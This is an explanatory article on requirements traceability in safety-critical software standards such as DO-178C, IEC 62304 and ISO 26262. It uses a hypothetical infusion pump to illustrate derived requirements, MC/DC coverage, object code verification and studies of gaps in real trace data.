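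A team may write one tier of requirements instead of two. European authorities were concerned about this, and the companion document recommends against it because a large jump between tiers can leave gaps that make a proper traceability analysis impossible. The document also discourages writing most low-level requirements in pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a program. Unintended functions are harder to identify in such requirements, and tests based on them are less able to detect missing functionality.

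Level B adds independence, which means that someone other than the author must do certain checks. It adds no new kind of link. The ten objectives that Holloway and Graydon list under independence at this level include showing that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, but none is about traceability. So a second person must judge whether `stop_on_air()` does what its requirement says, while the programmer may confirm that the link exists. This is sensible because misjudging whether code meets its requirement is more dangerous than a clerical error and harder to spot.

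Level A adds an objective about machine code that does not trace directly to any source code, which compilers and other tools can introduce.

All of this depends on the safety assessment choosing the right level. Holloway and Graydon warn that if software whose failure could destroy an aircraft were wrongly assigned to Level D, critical errors would be more likely to get in and go unnoticed. The trace data would not reveal the mistake, because it could be complete for Level D.

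### Trace data and derived requirements

DO-178C made trace data a distinct item that a team must produce and control. The committee aimed to modernize the standard "without raising the bar" and did not prescribe a format, so a team can use a matrix, a database or anything else that shows the association in both directions. Holloway and Graydon found that at Level C one of the standard's tables requires stricter control of trace data than another does, and they suggest assuming that the stricter one applies.

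The revision also clarified what counts as a derived requirement. A derived requirement usually traces to no higher-level requirement, but one that does can also be derived if it specifies behavior beyond what the higher-level requirement contains. Pothon notes that the old definition already allowed this reading.

The pump's three-reading rule is an example. It traces to SW-1, and an engineer might add it to avoid false alarms from a noisy sensor. But it also makes the software ignore any bubble that passes the sensor in less than 40 milliseconds, which SW-1 does not specify. A search of the matrix for requirements without a parent would miss it. DO-178C requires the team to give the reason for each derived requirement, and to pass the requirement and its reason to the people responsible for the system, including those doing the safety assessment. They could then ask how large a bubble can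 get past in that time.

### Where hazards come into the links

DO-178C's links start from the system requirements because the safety assessment deals with hazards separately. NASA includes hazards in the software team's own trace data. Under SWE-052, NASA requires two-way links between software requirements and higher-level requirements, system hazards, design components, verifications, and non-conformances (recorded failures to meet a requirement). It also requires two-way links between design components and code.

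NASA requires all six traceability links for Classes A to C, which range from software for crewed spacecraft to software that supports missions. Class D, for basic science and engineering software, requires only the links from software requirements to hazards, verifications and non-conformances. Class F, for general business and office computing, requires the same links as Class D, but with higher-level requirements instead of hazards.

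Neither NASA's Class D nor DO-178C's Level D requires a team to trace requirements to code. A NASA team in Class D must link its requirements to hazards but not to higher-level requirements, while an avionics team at Level D must link them to higher-level requirements but not to hazards. Suppose an engineer wants to relax SW-2 so that the pump restarts without waiting for a nurse. The NASA team's links would lead the engineer directly to H-1, the hazard of air in a vein. The avionics team's links would lead only to SYS-1, and the engineer would need the separate safety assessment to find out why SYS-1 matters.

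The earliest recorded versions of SWE-052 covered only the link between software requirements and higher-level requirements. Revision C of NASA's software engineering requirements merged three related rules into it and added links to hazards and non-conformances. Revision D replaced "test procedures" with "verification(s)", which also covers analyses and inspections. The links to non-conformances are unusual among these standards, and they help a reviewer see which known defects affect a given requirement.

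NASA does not prescribe how a project records its traceability links, but it evaluates the chosen method for possible errors. An earlier version of its handbook entry on the subject allows small projects to use a spreadsheet or a text document, but warns that these will not update themselves when a requirement or design changes. It also says that a project with little money can spend more effort on tracing its most important requirements and less on the others.

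IEC 62304 requires hazards to be traced further into the software than NASA does. For Class B and C software, the manufacturer must document a chain from the hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, the specific cause, the measure that controls the risk, and the verification of that measure. The pump's matrix doesn't list causes. Its engineers would have to add, for example, that the air monitor might miss a bubble because an overloaded processor skipped a reading, that a separate timer stops the motor if readings cease, and that somebody has tested the timer.

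IEC 62304 is better than DO-178C at showing why a piece of software matters to a patient, but it is less demanding about code. Its traceability clauses do not require a link from each requirement to the function that implements it, although makers of Class B and C software must verify the units of code.

In its 2005 guidance, the FDA asked for a separate traceability analysis connecting requirements, specifications, hazards and tests. In its 2023 guidance, it no longer asks for this document but expects the links to be visible across the rest of the submission. A device needs Enhanced documentation if, without risk controls, a software failure could lead to death or serious injury. The pump would need it, so its maker would have to submit the detailed software design as well as the requirements.

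### Objectives and recommended techniques

DO-178C sets objectives and describes activities for meeting them, but Holloway and Graydon point out that an applicant may adopt different activities. By contrast, IEC 61508-3 supplements its ordinary requirements with tables that grade techniques for each safety integrity level. A team that leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why and should agree the reason with the assessor.

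Those tables list tracing as a technique, with separate entries for forward and backward traces between particular artifacts. These are usually graded "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. One link is compulsory at every level, because a clause outside the tables requires the software safety requirements to be traceable to the safety requirements of the whole system.

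*Traceability Management for Safety Software*, a page from the European research project VALU3S, lists traces that closely resemble those in IEC 61508. Eight run forward and seven backward, and they cover the plans for validating and modifying the product as well as the product itself. Code appears only in the backward list, in the trace from code to detailed design. Backward tracing is meant to check that a requirement justifies each decision, since a decision without one adds complexity without meeting a real need. The page also lists as a drawback that tracing usually takes a lot of time.

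The rail standards also grade techniques, but their top grade is stronger. EN 50128 made traceability mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and EN 50716 largely carried over its approach. EN 50128 also required teams to demonstrate that anything they could not trace adequately had no bearing on safety. This requirement resembles innocuity, one of the three Overarching Properties proposed for aviation. Under such a rule, the pump's maker would have to write a requirement for `purge_line()` or remove it, because a function that runs the motor at full speed does bear on safety.

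ISO 26262 combines the two approaches. Its tables grade techniques by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. But its main traceability rule, in part 8, is an ordinary requirement that applies at every ASIL. Part 6, on software, adds that the architecture must be verifiable, and a note explains that this implies links in both directions between the architecture and the software safety requirements. A higher ASIL mostly makes the recommended design and testing methods more rigorous, without changing the links.

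The traceability rule in part 8 of ISO 26262 covers safety requirements, whereas DO-178C covers all requirements on the software. A car maker could therefore trace every safety requirement to its design and tests and still have functions that trace to no requirement. Other parts of ISO 26262 deal with keeping such functions from interfering with safety, but the traceability rule alone gives no one a reason to look for them.

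DO-178C makes traceability an objective in its own right, so a team has less freedom to choose its methods here than a standard based on objectives would in principle allow. A team that could show convincingly by other means that its code contains no undocumented function would still have to produce the links or persuade the authority to accept an alternative. The graded tables in IEC 61508-3 are more flexible, and a team working at SIL 1 could quite easily leave out many of the same links, but this makes the evidence weaker at the lower levels.

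ECSS-E-ST-40C is closer to DO-178C in how far its links extend. The supplier traces the customer's requirements to its own technical specification, and then to the design, the code and the tests, and delivers matrices for the customer to examine at successive project reviews. An annex lists which requirements apply at each criticality category. Successive reviews work better than a single submission at the end because a supplier that has to show a matrix while the design is still open will find it harder to assemble all the links afterwards.

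### Editions and revisions

DO-178C dates from December 2011, and no later edition has replaced it. The FAA recognizes it in a circular that the agency still listed as active in March 2026. NASA's handbook takes the text of SWE-052 from revision D of NASA's software engineering requirements, issued in 2022. EN 50716 appeared in 2023. It replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657, a separate standard for software on board trains, after a transition period that ran until late 2026. The first revision of ECSS-E-ST-40C came out in April 2025.

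In 2025, committees were revising the other three international standards, working on third editions of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 and a second edition of IEC 62304. An earlier draft of the second edition of IEC 62304 had failed to win approval in 2021. Contracts and regulators usually name the edition that applies, so a new edition doesn't immediately change a team's obligations.

Old editions can also stay in use for a long time. The FAA lets a company with established DO-178B processes use them for new software if the processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and have not changed significantly. The company may not claim that the resulting software satisfies DO-178C. Software approved under DO-178A, which dates from 1985, can go into a new aircraft unmodified if its original level was high enough and its service history is acceptable.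 A reviewer in 2026 may therefore examine trace records that predate the current definition of trace data.

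## How is each line of code tied to a requirement?

Most lines of code have no trace link of their own. In avionics, engineers typically link a requirement to a function, run tests written from the requirements, and measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. They then have to explain any code that the tests missed. The infusion pump can illustrate this process if we assume its maker works to Level A of DO-178C, the most demanding level.

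### From a requirement to a decision in the code

SW-1, the high-level requirement to stop the motor within half a second of an air signal, leaves open how often to read the sensor and how many readings of air to wait for. The designer settles such details in low-level requirements:

- LL-1: Read the sensor every 20 milliseconds, and treat air as detected after three consecutive readings of air.
- LL-2: If air is detected and the pump is not priming, command the motor to stop.
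- LL-3: Treat the pump as priming from the moment a nurse presses the prime button until the nurse presses it again.

Priming means filling a new tube with fluid before connecting it to the patient. The tube starts full of air, so without the exception in LL-2, the air monitor would stop the motor at once and nobody could prime the pump.

In Ada, a programming language common in avionics, the central lines of `stop_on_air()` might be:

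```
if Air_Detected and not Priming then
   Stop_Motor;
end if;
```

The expression between `if` and `then` is a decision. Its true-or-false parts, `Air_Detected` and `Priming`, are conditions. The team links SW-1 to LL-1 and LL-2, and links both of those to `stop_on_air()`.

### Why the priming exception goes back to the safety analysts

SW-1 contains no exception for priming. The designer had a good reason to add one, but "not priming" is a derived requirement, so the team has to send it to the safety analysts along with that reason. The exception also conflicts with SW-1, so the team has to amend SW-1.

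A nurse could prime the tube, connect the patient and forget to press the button again, leaving `Priming` true. When a bubble then reaches the sensor, `Air_Detected` becomes true, but the decision as a whole is false, so the motor pushes the bubble into the patient's vein even though the software meets LL-1, LL-2 and LL-3. Another nurse, tired of alarms, might press the prime button to flush out a small bubble without disconnecting the patient first.

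A software designer probably doesn't know how often nurses do such things, and may not think to ask. The safety analysts can treat the exception as a new cause of H-1, the hazard of air in a vein. They might require the pump to end priming automatically after 30 seconds, or to cancel it when a nurse starts an infusion. The team would link the new requirement to H-1, so anyone who later wanted to relax it could see why it was there.

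All this depends on someone recognizing that the exception is derived. As with the three-reading rule, a search for requirements without a parent won't find it, because LL-2 traces to SW-1. The exception may also never become a requirement. A programmer might find during bench testing that the pump won't prime and add `and not Priming` to the code without recording a requirement.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites an observation that developers of any non-trivial program almost always create structure that can't be deduced from its top-level specifications. Derived requirements exist to document that structure. If developers leave them out, nobody is likely to write tests for the structure, and a check that every requirement has a test will still pass.

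### The dispute over merging requirement levels

A team could save some paperwork by keeping SW-1 and LL-2 in a single list. DO-178B, the previous edition, seemed to allow this, because high-level requirements also counted as low-level ones if programmers wrote source code directly from them. This suited very simple software, but some applicants used it for complex products.

LDRA's *Object code verification* describes the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) as a group of aviation regulators from Asia, Europe and the Americas. CAST wrote papers to clarify ambiguous points in the standards. Its 2003 position paper, CAST-15, recommended against merging the two levels. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a non-binding proposed memorandum, makes much the same case.

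EASA accepts a single level of software requirements when the system requirements are so detailed that a programmer can write code after one step of refinement. The applicant must justify the choice and show how the project will still meet every objective. EASA objects when a team writes high-level requirements, adds low-level ones to the same document during design, and records no links between the two levels.

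In such a document, LL-2 would be one more line somewhere below SW-1, and nothing would prompt a reviewer to compare the two and notice the exception for priming. EASA warns that a team could miss derived requirements in this way, which could affect safety. An engineer who wanted to relax the half-second limit would also have to read the whole list to find the requirements that depend on it. The two levels need different tests too, because a tester can check many high-level requirements on the complete system but typically can't check low-level ones there.

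The applicants' position has some merit. On a simple product, the two levels can be nearly identical, and links between them are then of little use. The usual distinction, that high-level requirements state what the software does and low-level ones state how, is also less clear than it sounds. For example, waiting for three readings looks like a "how", but it determines how large a bubble can reach the patient.

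EASA argues from how the process works and gives no defect figures comparing merged and unmerged projects. Most of its objections are to losing links and labels, so a team would avoid most of the trouble if it kept one database, marked each requirement's level and linked LL-2 to SW-1. DO-178C still allows a single level of requirements, with an added note that the applicant may have to justify using it. The pump's maker would do better with two levels, because the priming exception appears in the step between them.

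### How fine should the links be?

DO-178C doesn't fix how much code a single link from a requirement may cover. EASA reprints an answer, from the companion document to DO-178B, that leaves the choice to the developer. A link can end at a module, a procedure or a single line. Links need to be fine enough for people to find the relevant code efficiently, but not so fine that the trace data becomes a burden to maintain.

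Suppose the pump's air monitor is a file of 2,000 lines and 40 functions. One of them, `purge_line()`, runs the motor at full speed and has no requirement. A link from SW-1 to the whole file would be accurate, but it wouldn't show which functions implement SW-1. Someone tracing backwards would find a requirement for the file and might conclude that everything in it belonged there, including `purge_line()`. A reviewer checking whether the code satisfied SW-1 would have to read all 2,000 lines.

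If SW-1 is linked to `stop_on_air()`, the reviewer has perhaps 20 lines to read, and `purge_line()` stands out because it has no link. But a link to the whole function still wouldn't reveal an extra condition inside it. If the programmer had added `and not Priming` without telling anyone, the matrix would look the same.

Links to individual lines could expose it, but programmers would have to update them with almost every edit, and many lines serve several requirements. The companion document suggests combining a matrix that gives the general location with comments in the code that give finer detail. The pump's programmer could put the label LL-2 in a comment beside the decision.

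### Structural coverage as a check on the links

Testing lets the team examine the code inside a function without linking every line to a requirement. The testers first check that every requirement has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. They then run those tests and measure structural coverage, the extent to which the tests exercised the code.

Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, explain why a team needs both to check its tests against the requirements and to measure structural coverage. Checking the tests against the requirements generally reveals a requirement that has no code. Structural coverage generally doesn't, because there is no code for the tests to miss, but it generally reveals code that has no requirement.

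DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage. Statement coverage applies at Levels A, B and C, decision coverage at Levels A and B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) only at Level A.

- Statement coverage: the tests execute every statement at least once.
- Decision coverage: every decision comes out true at least once and false at least once.
- MC/DC: in addition, every condition takes both values, and the tests show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

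For the pump's decision, three tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Air detected | Priming | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air during infusion | True | False | Motor stops |
| No air during infusion | False | False | Motor keeps running |
| Air during priming | True | True | Motor keeps running |

The two infusion tests differ only in whether there is air, so they show that `Air_Detected` affects the outcome. The two tests with air differ only in whether the pump is priming, so they show the same for `Priming`. The team doesn't need to test the remaining combination, priming without air.

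In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes up to 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that two logical expressions in the software of five Level A systems from two airplane models had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC might take only 37 tests. About four-fifths of the expressions in these systems had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage does.

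A Level B team, using only the weaker measures, could report complete coverage without ever testing the exception. The pump's original test, T-1, simulates air during an infusion. The software evaluates the decision on every cycle, so the decision is false before the signal arrives and true afterwards. T-1 therefore achieves full statement and decision coverage of these lines without ever putting the pump into priming mode. Some other test would have to execute the statement that sets `Priming`, but that test need not involve air.

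The result also depends on how the programmer structures the code. If the programmer had put `if not Priming` inside `if Air_Detected`, each would be a separate decision, and decision coverage would require a test with air during priming.

### What unexercised code can mean

At Level A, the coverage analysis would show that no test had combined air with priming. The tester could close the gap by reading in the code that the motor should keep running and writing a test that expects this. The test would pass, but it would only confirm that the code behaves as written. As Hayhurst and colleagues explain, tests written from code can't reveal that a requirement is missing from the code, and the tester tends to accept the code's output as correct.

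The tester should go back to the requirements instead. If LL-2 is there, the team has forgotten a test. If no requirement mentions priming, the team has found an undocumented derived requirement, and the safety analysts can review it before the pump is connected to a patient.

A coverage gap can also reveal a coding error. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types B in place of A. All four tests pass on the faulty code. They would have achieved MC/DC on the correct code, but not on the faulty code, because its structure is different. The engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should find the mistake.

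Sometimes no test written from the requirements ought to reach the code. DO-178C distinguishes several cases:

- Dead code exists by mistake, can't run in any operational configuration and traces to no requirement. An example is a branch that handles a fourth reading of air when the function always exits after the third. The team normally removes it.
- Deactivated code traces to a requirement, but the designers don't intend it to run in this configuration. An example is a routine for a second tube that only a larger model of the pump has. The team may keep it but must show that it can't run by accident.
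- Extraneous code is any code that traces to no requirement. It includes dead code, but also code that can run.

If some menu option can start `purge_line()`, the function is extraneous but not dead, which makes it more dangerous. If the team finds that a programmer wrote it to fill the tube during priming, the function needs a requirement. The safety analysts need to see that requirement too, because the function runs the motor at full speed while the air monitor can't stop it.

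Coverage alone might not expose `purge_line()`. If a tester primes the pump during another test, the function runs and the tool counts it as exercised. To prevent this, the companion document counts code as exercised only if somebody has also compared its behavior with the requirement it traces to. Nobody can make that comparison for `purge_line()`, because it has no requirement.

### Thresholds and shared data

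Full coverage doesn't show that the code is correct. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, points out in *Coverage vs. Correctness* that a team could reach 100% coverage even if every test failed.

Wrong code can also pass its tests with full coverage. Suppose the programmer mistakenly made the software wait for ten consecutive readings of air instead of the three that LL-1 specifies. The motor would still stop in about 200 milliseconds, well within the limit in SW-1, so T-1 would pass. But the software would ignore bubbles that pass the sensor in less than 180 milliseconds, compared with 40 under LL-1. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing a numerical limit just below, at and just above its value, which is more than MC/DC requires. For the pump, that means testing with two, three and four consecutive readings of air.

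Data passed between components can also cause problems. The user interface sets `Priming`, and the air monitor reads it. If the interface updated the flag only once a second, the air monitor could ignore air for up to a second after the nurse ended priming. A tester who examined the air monitor alone, setting the flag by hand, would miss this delay.

Engineers call such a dependence data coupling. EASA says the committee behind DO-178B added an objective on coupling because tests could cover the requirements and the code without fully exercising the assembled program. The objective applies at Levels A to C, and EASA expects that teams will typically do the coupling analysis on tests of the final build.

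### Code that the compiler adds

All the links so far end at source code, which the processor can't run. A compiler translates it into object code, which the processor can run, and may add instructions that correspond to nothing the programmer wrote. At Level A, the team must find these additions and verify that they are correct. DO-178B mentioned only the compiler as their source. DO-178C, as quoted by Rapita Systems, also covers the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, and any "other means".

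The pump's programmer might store the last three sensor readings in an array and set them all to "no air" in one line of source code. The compiler could turn that line into a loop with its own counter and branch. If the loop stopped one reading short, the value left in the array might falsely indicate air or hide real air. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016), a 545-page sample of the required analysis, lists array initialization, loops and the conversion of real numbers to integers among the Ada constructs that need additional verification.

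The study examines the output of a single compiler version, for language constructs on their own and in some combinations. AdaCore follows an approach from another position paper, CAST-12, in which the team identifies the untraceable object code and verifies it. Results for one compiler and one group of settings may not hold for another. A reply in *source code to object code tracetability*, a GCC mailing list thread, warns someone planning such an analysis that a common optimization setting can remove some source constructs entirely because nothing uses their results. Any link to those constructs then points to source code that has no counterpart in the product.

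Hayhurst and colleagues explain that when a compiler adds object code, a team's duty covers only the sequences that don't trace to source, contrary to the common belief that the team must achieve MC/DC on the object code. But they also cite an estimate that, in code with a lot of logic, tests that execute every source statement might execute 75% or less of the object code.

Some teams prefer to measure coverage on the object code directly, by checking that the tests take every branch both ways. Chilenski and Kurtz show that this isn't equivalent to MC/DC in general. Suppose the motor must also stop if someone opens the pump's door, so that the decision becomes "(air detected or door open) and not priming". If the program stops evaluating as soon as the outcome is certain, three tests can take every branch both ways:

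- no air and a closed door during infusion;
- air during infusion;
- an open door, without air, during priming.

The motor should stop only in the test with air during infusion. But a program in which the door had no effect would give the same three results. MC/DC requires a fourth test, with the door open and no air during infusion, which would expose the fault.

Chilenski and Kurtz mainly studied object-oriented languages, whose compilers generate code to create and destroy the program's objects. They concluded that a team measuring coverage on object code compiled from these languages would need to trace that code to the source code at Levels B and C as well.

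Comparing source code with object code by hand is slow, but parts of the work can be automated. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe two tools they developed for an Airbus control system, one for tracing source code to object code and one for analyzing coupling. The tracing tool tries to prove that the object code has the same branching structure as the source, then looks for memory accesses that the source doesn't explain. The certification authorities accepted the workflow for Level A, though an engineer still has to verify any added code that the tool finds.

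## What do reviewers find when they inspect real trace data?

Researchers who have examined real trace data, including records that manufacturers prepared for regulators, have mostly found gaps. A team that followed the standards closely would have a complete and current traceability matrix by the time anyone outside the company saw it.

### Ten submissions to the FDA

The most direct evidence comes from medical devices. Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, evaluated the trace data in ten submissions to the FDA. They observed nine widespread problems, which made it harder for the agency's reviewers to judge in good time whether the products were safe. The problems included these, with examples from the infusion pump:

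- Missing trace paths: the matrix has no route at all between two kinds of artifact, such as hazards and tests.
- Missing links: SW-1 has a link to a test, but SW-2 doesn't.
- Redundant links: H-1 is linked to T-1 directly as well as through the requirements, so the team has to update both routes after a change.
- Inconsistencies: the matrix shows T-1 as a test of SW-2, but the test document mentions only SW-1.
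- Poor granularity: SW-1 is linked to a file of 2,000 lines.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues report that every submission made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies. The reasons for individual links were also very difficult to understand. Suppose the pump's matrix linked H-1, the hazard of air in a vein, to a requirement about battery voltage. There might be a good reason, such as a sensor that misses bubbles when the battery is low, but a reviewer who had only the matrix would have to guess it or write to the manufacturer and wait for a reply.

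Mäder and colleagues assessed only ten submissions, and they did so by hand. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) objects that their assessment was neither systematic nor reproducible, so another group might have counted the problems differently. The objection is unlikely to reflect rivalry, since Mäder supervised Rempel's thesis.

### Seven projects and four guidelines

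Rempel had already worked on a more systematic method with Mäder, Tobias Kuschke and Jane Cleland-Huang. In a 2014 study, they built formal models of guidelines, namely DO-178B for aircraft, part 6 of ISO 26262 for cars, the FDA's guidance on submissions, and the European space standard ECSS-E-40. Each model lists the kinds of artifact that a guideline mentions and the links it prescribes between them. The researchers defined ten types of problem and checked the trace data of seven safety-critical projects against the relevant models. None of the projects fully conformed.

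Rempel's thesis divides this kind of assessment into four steps. The assessor collects a project's artifacts and links, identifies their kinds, matches them to the kinds that the guideline requires, and then looks for problems. The matching step is easy to get wrong. If the pump's team called its software requirements "control rules" and the assessor didn't recognize them, a program could report that a whole trace path was missing when every link was there.

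The simplest measure of the gaps is link completeness:

link completeness = (required links that exist) / (all required links)

Suppose a guideline requires each software requirement to link to one system requirement, one design element and one test. The pump has two software requirements, so it needs six links, and its original matrix has them all. If the link from SW-2 to T-1 disappears, completeness falls to 5/6, or about 83%.

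A team could restore the fraction to 100% by deleting SW-2. The three links still required would all exist, but nothing would require the pump to stay stopped until a nurse acknowledged the alarm. The fraction also gives every link the same weight, and it doesn't fall when a link points to the wrong function.

Some gaps have an understandable cause. One of the seven projects, Gene-Auto, is an open-source program that turns diagrams from engineering tools such as Simulink into C or Ada code. Its developers did most of the work in a research project between 2006 and 2008, which produced a fairly mature prototype.

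Andres Toom, who worked on Gene-Auto, explained at the Dagstuhl seminar why the team had not explicitly traced its source code and test cases to requirements. The developers were still clarifying the requirements, so they saw little use in managing every link rigorously at that stage. They also thought the clear architecture left minimal risk of the software deviating from its high-level requirements. The first reason is sensible for a prototype, but the second wouldn't satisfy a certifier, who wants links partly to avoid depending on the developers' confidence in their own design.

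### How far the findings apply

Several of the other projects were also openly available tools or components, not certified products, so the study doesn't show that airliners fly with most of their trace links missing. The finding that none fully conformed rests on a strict test, because a project with one missing link fails it just as Gene-Auto does.

DO-178C had already replaced DO-178B when the study appeared, and the other three guidelines have since had new editions or revisions. Anyone repeating the study would have to rebuild the models, and the results would depend heavily on the assurance level.

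However, the ten FDA submissions were real and had similar problems. Rempel describes a study by Panesar-Walawege and colleagues, who modeled the chain of evidence that IEC 61508 requires and found links missing in the project they checked. Shiva Nejati, who studied software for ships and offshore facilities, told the Dagstuhl seminar that links between safety requirements and design often lack the detail that certifiers need for a systematic inspection. There is good reason to believe that gaps are common in safety-critical projects, but much less evidence about how large they are in products that regulators have approved.

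More recent reports suggest the problem persists, but they don't measure it in the same way. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, reports that FDA officials named poor documentation of software changes as a common problem when they review devices before sale, though they also said the vast majority of firms largely comply. Poor documentation of changes is different from missing links, but a change can't be traced if it was never recorded. In the car industry, *TVR* (2025) describes a company that spends several weeks a year checking by hand whether its requirements are consistent and correctly linked.

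There may be few comparable figures because few researchers work on the subject. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of traceability research, an expert on compliance auditing calls the subject a niche area and says the research rarely deals with links to regulations.

### Why links decay

Even a complete set of links becomes less accurate as people change the software. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Mona Rahimi singled out links between source code and requirements, because developers often restructure code without updating the links. Suppose a programmer splits the pump's `stop_on_air()` into two functions, one that counts the sensor readings and one that commands the motor. If only the first keeps the old name, the link from SW-1 leads to only one of the two functions that implement it. Every test still passes, and link completeness is still 100%.

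Another difficulty in large organizations is that the person who changes an artifact may not know what depends on it. Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022), in *When Traceability Goes Awry*, encountered this problem at a large telecommunications company. To learn why testers' efforts didn't seem to match the quality of the finished software, they needed to connect each requirement to its tests, but the company had no such links.

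The researchers tried to trace requirements to tests indirectly. The company linked requirements to issue reports, which describe defects. If each report named the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed the defect, the researchers could follow the commit to the relevant tests. But only about 10% of the reports named a commit. The researchers then tried to work backwards from the commits, since developers had to fill in a template with a field for the issue report. This produced few matches. In most of the 50 commit messages they read at random, either an automatic tool had filled in the template or a developer had used it to record code cleanup. They had to abandon the study.

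Fucci and colleagues suggest how such a situation can arise. Team A changes a central component and updates the links it knows about, but it knows little about Team B's artifacts, so some of those artifacts' links are now slightly wrong. Each change does little harm, but the errors accumulate, and each team may assume that another is maintaining the links. The company also kept requirements, issue reports and code in separate systems that didn't exchange information.

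The company nevertheless had thousands of developers and produced systems with millions of lines of code. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the literature may have overstated the need for traceability. This is plausible for a business that has other ways of coordinating its teams and doesn't have to prove to a regulator that its software is safe. The argument is weaker for an infusion pump maker, which can't wait until patients use the pump to discover its mistakes. Even at the telecommunications company, the missing links meant that nobody could establish how much testing a given requirement had received. Fucci and colleagues still stress the importance of links between requirements and tests, and advise companies to be selective about the rest.

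### Who bears the cost

Creating links takes time, especially if they are precise. Rempel cites measurements by Heindl and Biffl, who found that recording links to individual methods (roughly, functions) took an average of 45 minutes per requirement. Links to classes, the larger units that contain methods, took 10 minutes. For a project with 1,000 requirements, the method links would take 750 hours and the class links about 167. The precise links are more useful to the reviewer, but developers spend more than four times as long recording them and have to keep them up to date afterwards.

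In a 2005 study that Rempel discusses, Arkley and Riddle found that developers saw no immediate benefit from tracing and regarded it as a bureaucratic nuisance imposed by the quality team. The quality team had not properly explained what the links were for. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a study of 55 practitioners, who still widely saw tracing as costly manual work and said that rapid development cycles often broke their links.

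Nejati said that suppliers often had to go back and repair gaps in traceability, which could be very expensive and still give an unsatisfactory result. Small companies have particular trouble. Gilbert Regan, who assessed traceability at two medical device organizations, told the seminar that manufacturers in the field are often very small, have little experience of tracing, and must follow several standards with different requirements for links. They may therefore not know which links to record or how to record them.

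Larger companies can organize the work better, but they have a lot of it. In *Why and How Your Traceability Should Evolve*, Wohlrab, Pelliccione and colleagues (2020) followed Zenuity, a supplier of safety-critical car software, for three years. Its staff managed more than 200,000 links, mostly by hand. With 60 to 70 component teams of six to eight people, that is roughly 350 to 550 links per team member.

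Zenuity ran more than 40 quality checks on its data, including one that measured the share of customer requirements linked to its own functional requirements. Teams could leave links and safety analyses incomplete while exploring prototypes, but not when they delivered a product. A reviewer who inspected an early prototype might therefore find many of the same problems as in the FDA submissions without learning much about the final product. Wohlrab and colleagues had unusually good access because one of them worked for Zenuity and another for the maker of its traceability tool, but both employers had an interest in a favorable account.

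Allowing gaps early on works only if the team closes them while people still remember the design. Zenuity checked its links in every sprint, a short cycle of planned work. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019) report in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* that teams more commonly produce the safety arguments in a "big bang" near the end of development, or even immediately before an audit. Their evidence is a focus group of three experts, two from car makers and one from a medical device company, so it supports the claim that this practice exists better than the claim that it is common.

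### Do certifiers ask for too many links?

Cleland-Huang argued in a talk at Dagstuhl that certifiers are partly to blame, because they prescribe trace paths between almost every pair of artifact types but give only weak reasons for each one. Developers don't understand why they need so many links, so they deliver only some of them. Certifiers tend to accept this, and developers learn that they can deliver less than the rules require.

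The complaint about weak reasons is well supported. When Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C, they found that even the committee that wrote it agreed very little on why its objectives were necessary. The complaint about quantity fits the long lists of forward and backward traces associated with IEC 61508 better than it fits DO-178C, which doesn't require trace data to refer to hazards.

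It is harder to show that certifiers' leniency causes the gaps. A certifier who accepts an incomplete matrix may have found the missing information elsewhere, for instance by reading the test procedures, but the manufacturer sees only that the submission succeeded. Knowing which links were missing would help. If developers mostly leave out links that nobody would use, the rules are probably too broad, and certifiers could drop those demands and lose little. If they also leave out links from hazards to tests, narrowing the rules won't be enough, and certifiers would have to refuse incomplete submissions.

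In *Three steps for traceability in medical device software development quality and compliance* (2023), Paul Jones, who co-wrote the FDA study, writes that as an FDA reviewer he always looked for enough evidence to justify the manufacturer's claim that a device was safe and effective. That evidence came from many records, including those on design, quality assurance, corrections, and monitoring after sale. He needed to be able to trace between them to be confident in the claim.

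This covers much more than a path from a hazard to a test, perhaps because the FDA is assessing the company as well as the device. A white paper from Ketryx, based partly on Jones's experience, explains that the agency's authority rests on the premise that a company with a sound quality system can consistently produce a good product. A link between a hospital's complaint and the resulting design change is therefore useful evidence about the company, even if the hazard was minor.

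Jones joined Ketryx, which sells software for this kind of work, after 25 years at the FDA. He therefore has a commercial reason to emphasize traceability, but the 2013 study had already warned that weak trace data casts doubt on a product. That study, of which Cleland-Huang was also an author, recommended that manufacturers plan their links strategically to support safety assessment. Jones and Cleland-Huang both want links that a reviewer can use, though they may differ on how many a regulator needs.

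### The Big Freeze

Assessing and certifying a product takes so much money and effort that changing it afterwards is difficult. Rempel describes this as the "Big Freeze" problem.

Suppose the pump is already on sale when its maker learns that small bubbles are getting past the air monitor. Requiring two consecutive readings of air instead of three would cut the time in which a bubble can slip past from 40 milliseconds to 20, and the programmer might need to change only one number.

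The rest of the work takes much longer. The team has to revise the low-level requirement and ask the safety analysts whether more false alarms would lead nurses to ignore the pump. It must then review the code, change the tests just below and above the limit, rerun the affected tests and update the records. If the maker worked to Level A of DO-178C, it might also have to repeat some of its analysis of the object code. The maker could reasonably decide to save the change for the next model, even though it would make the present one safer.

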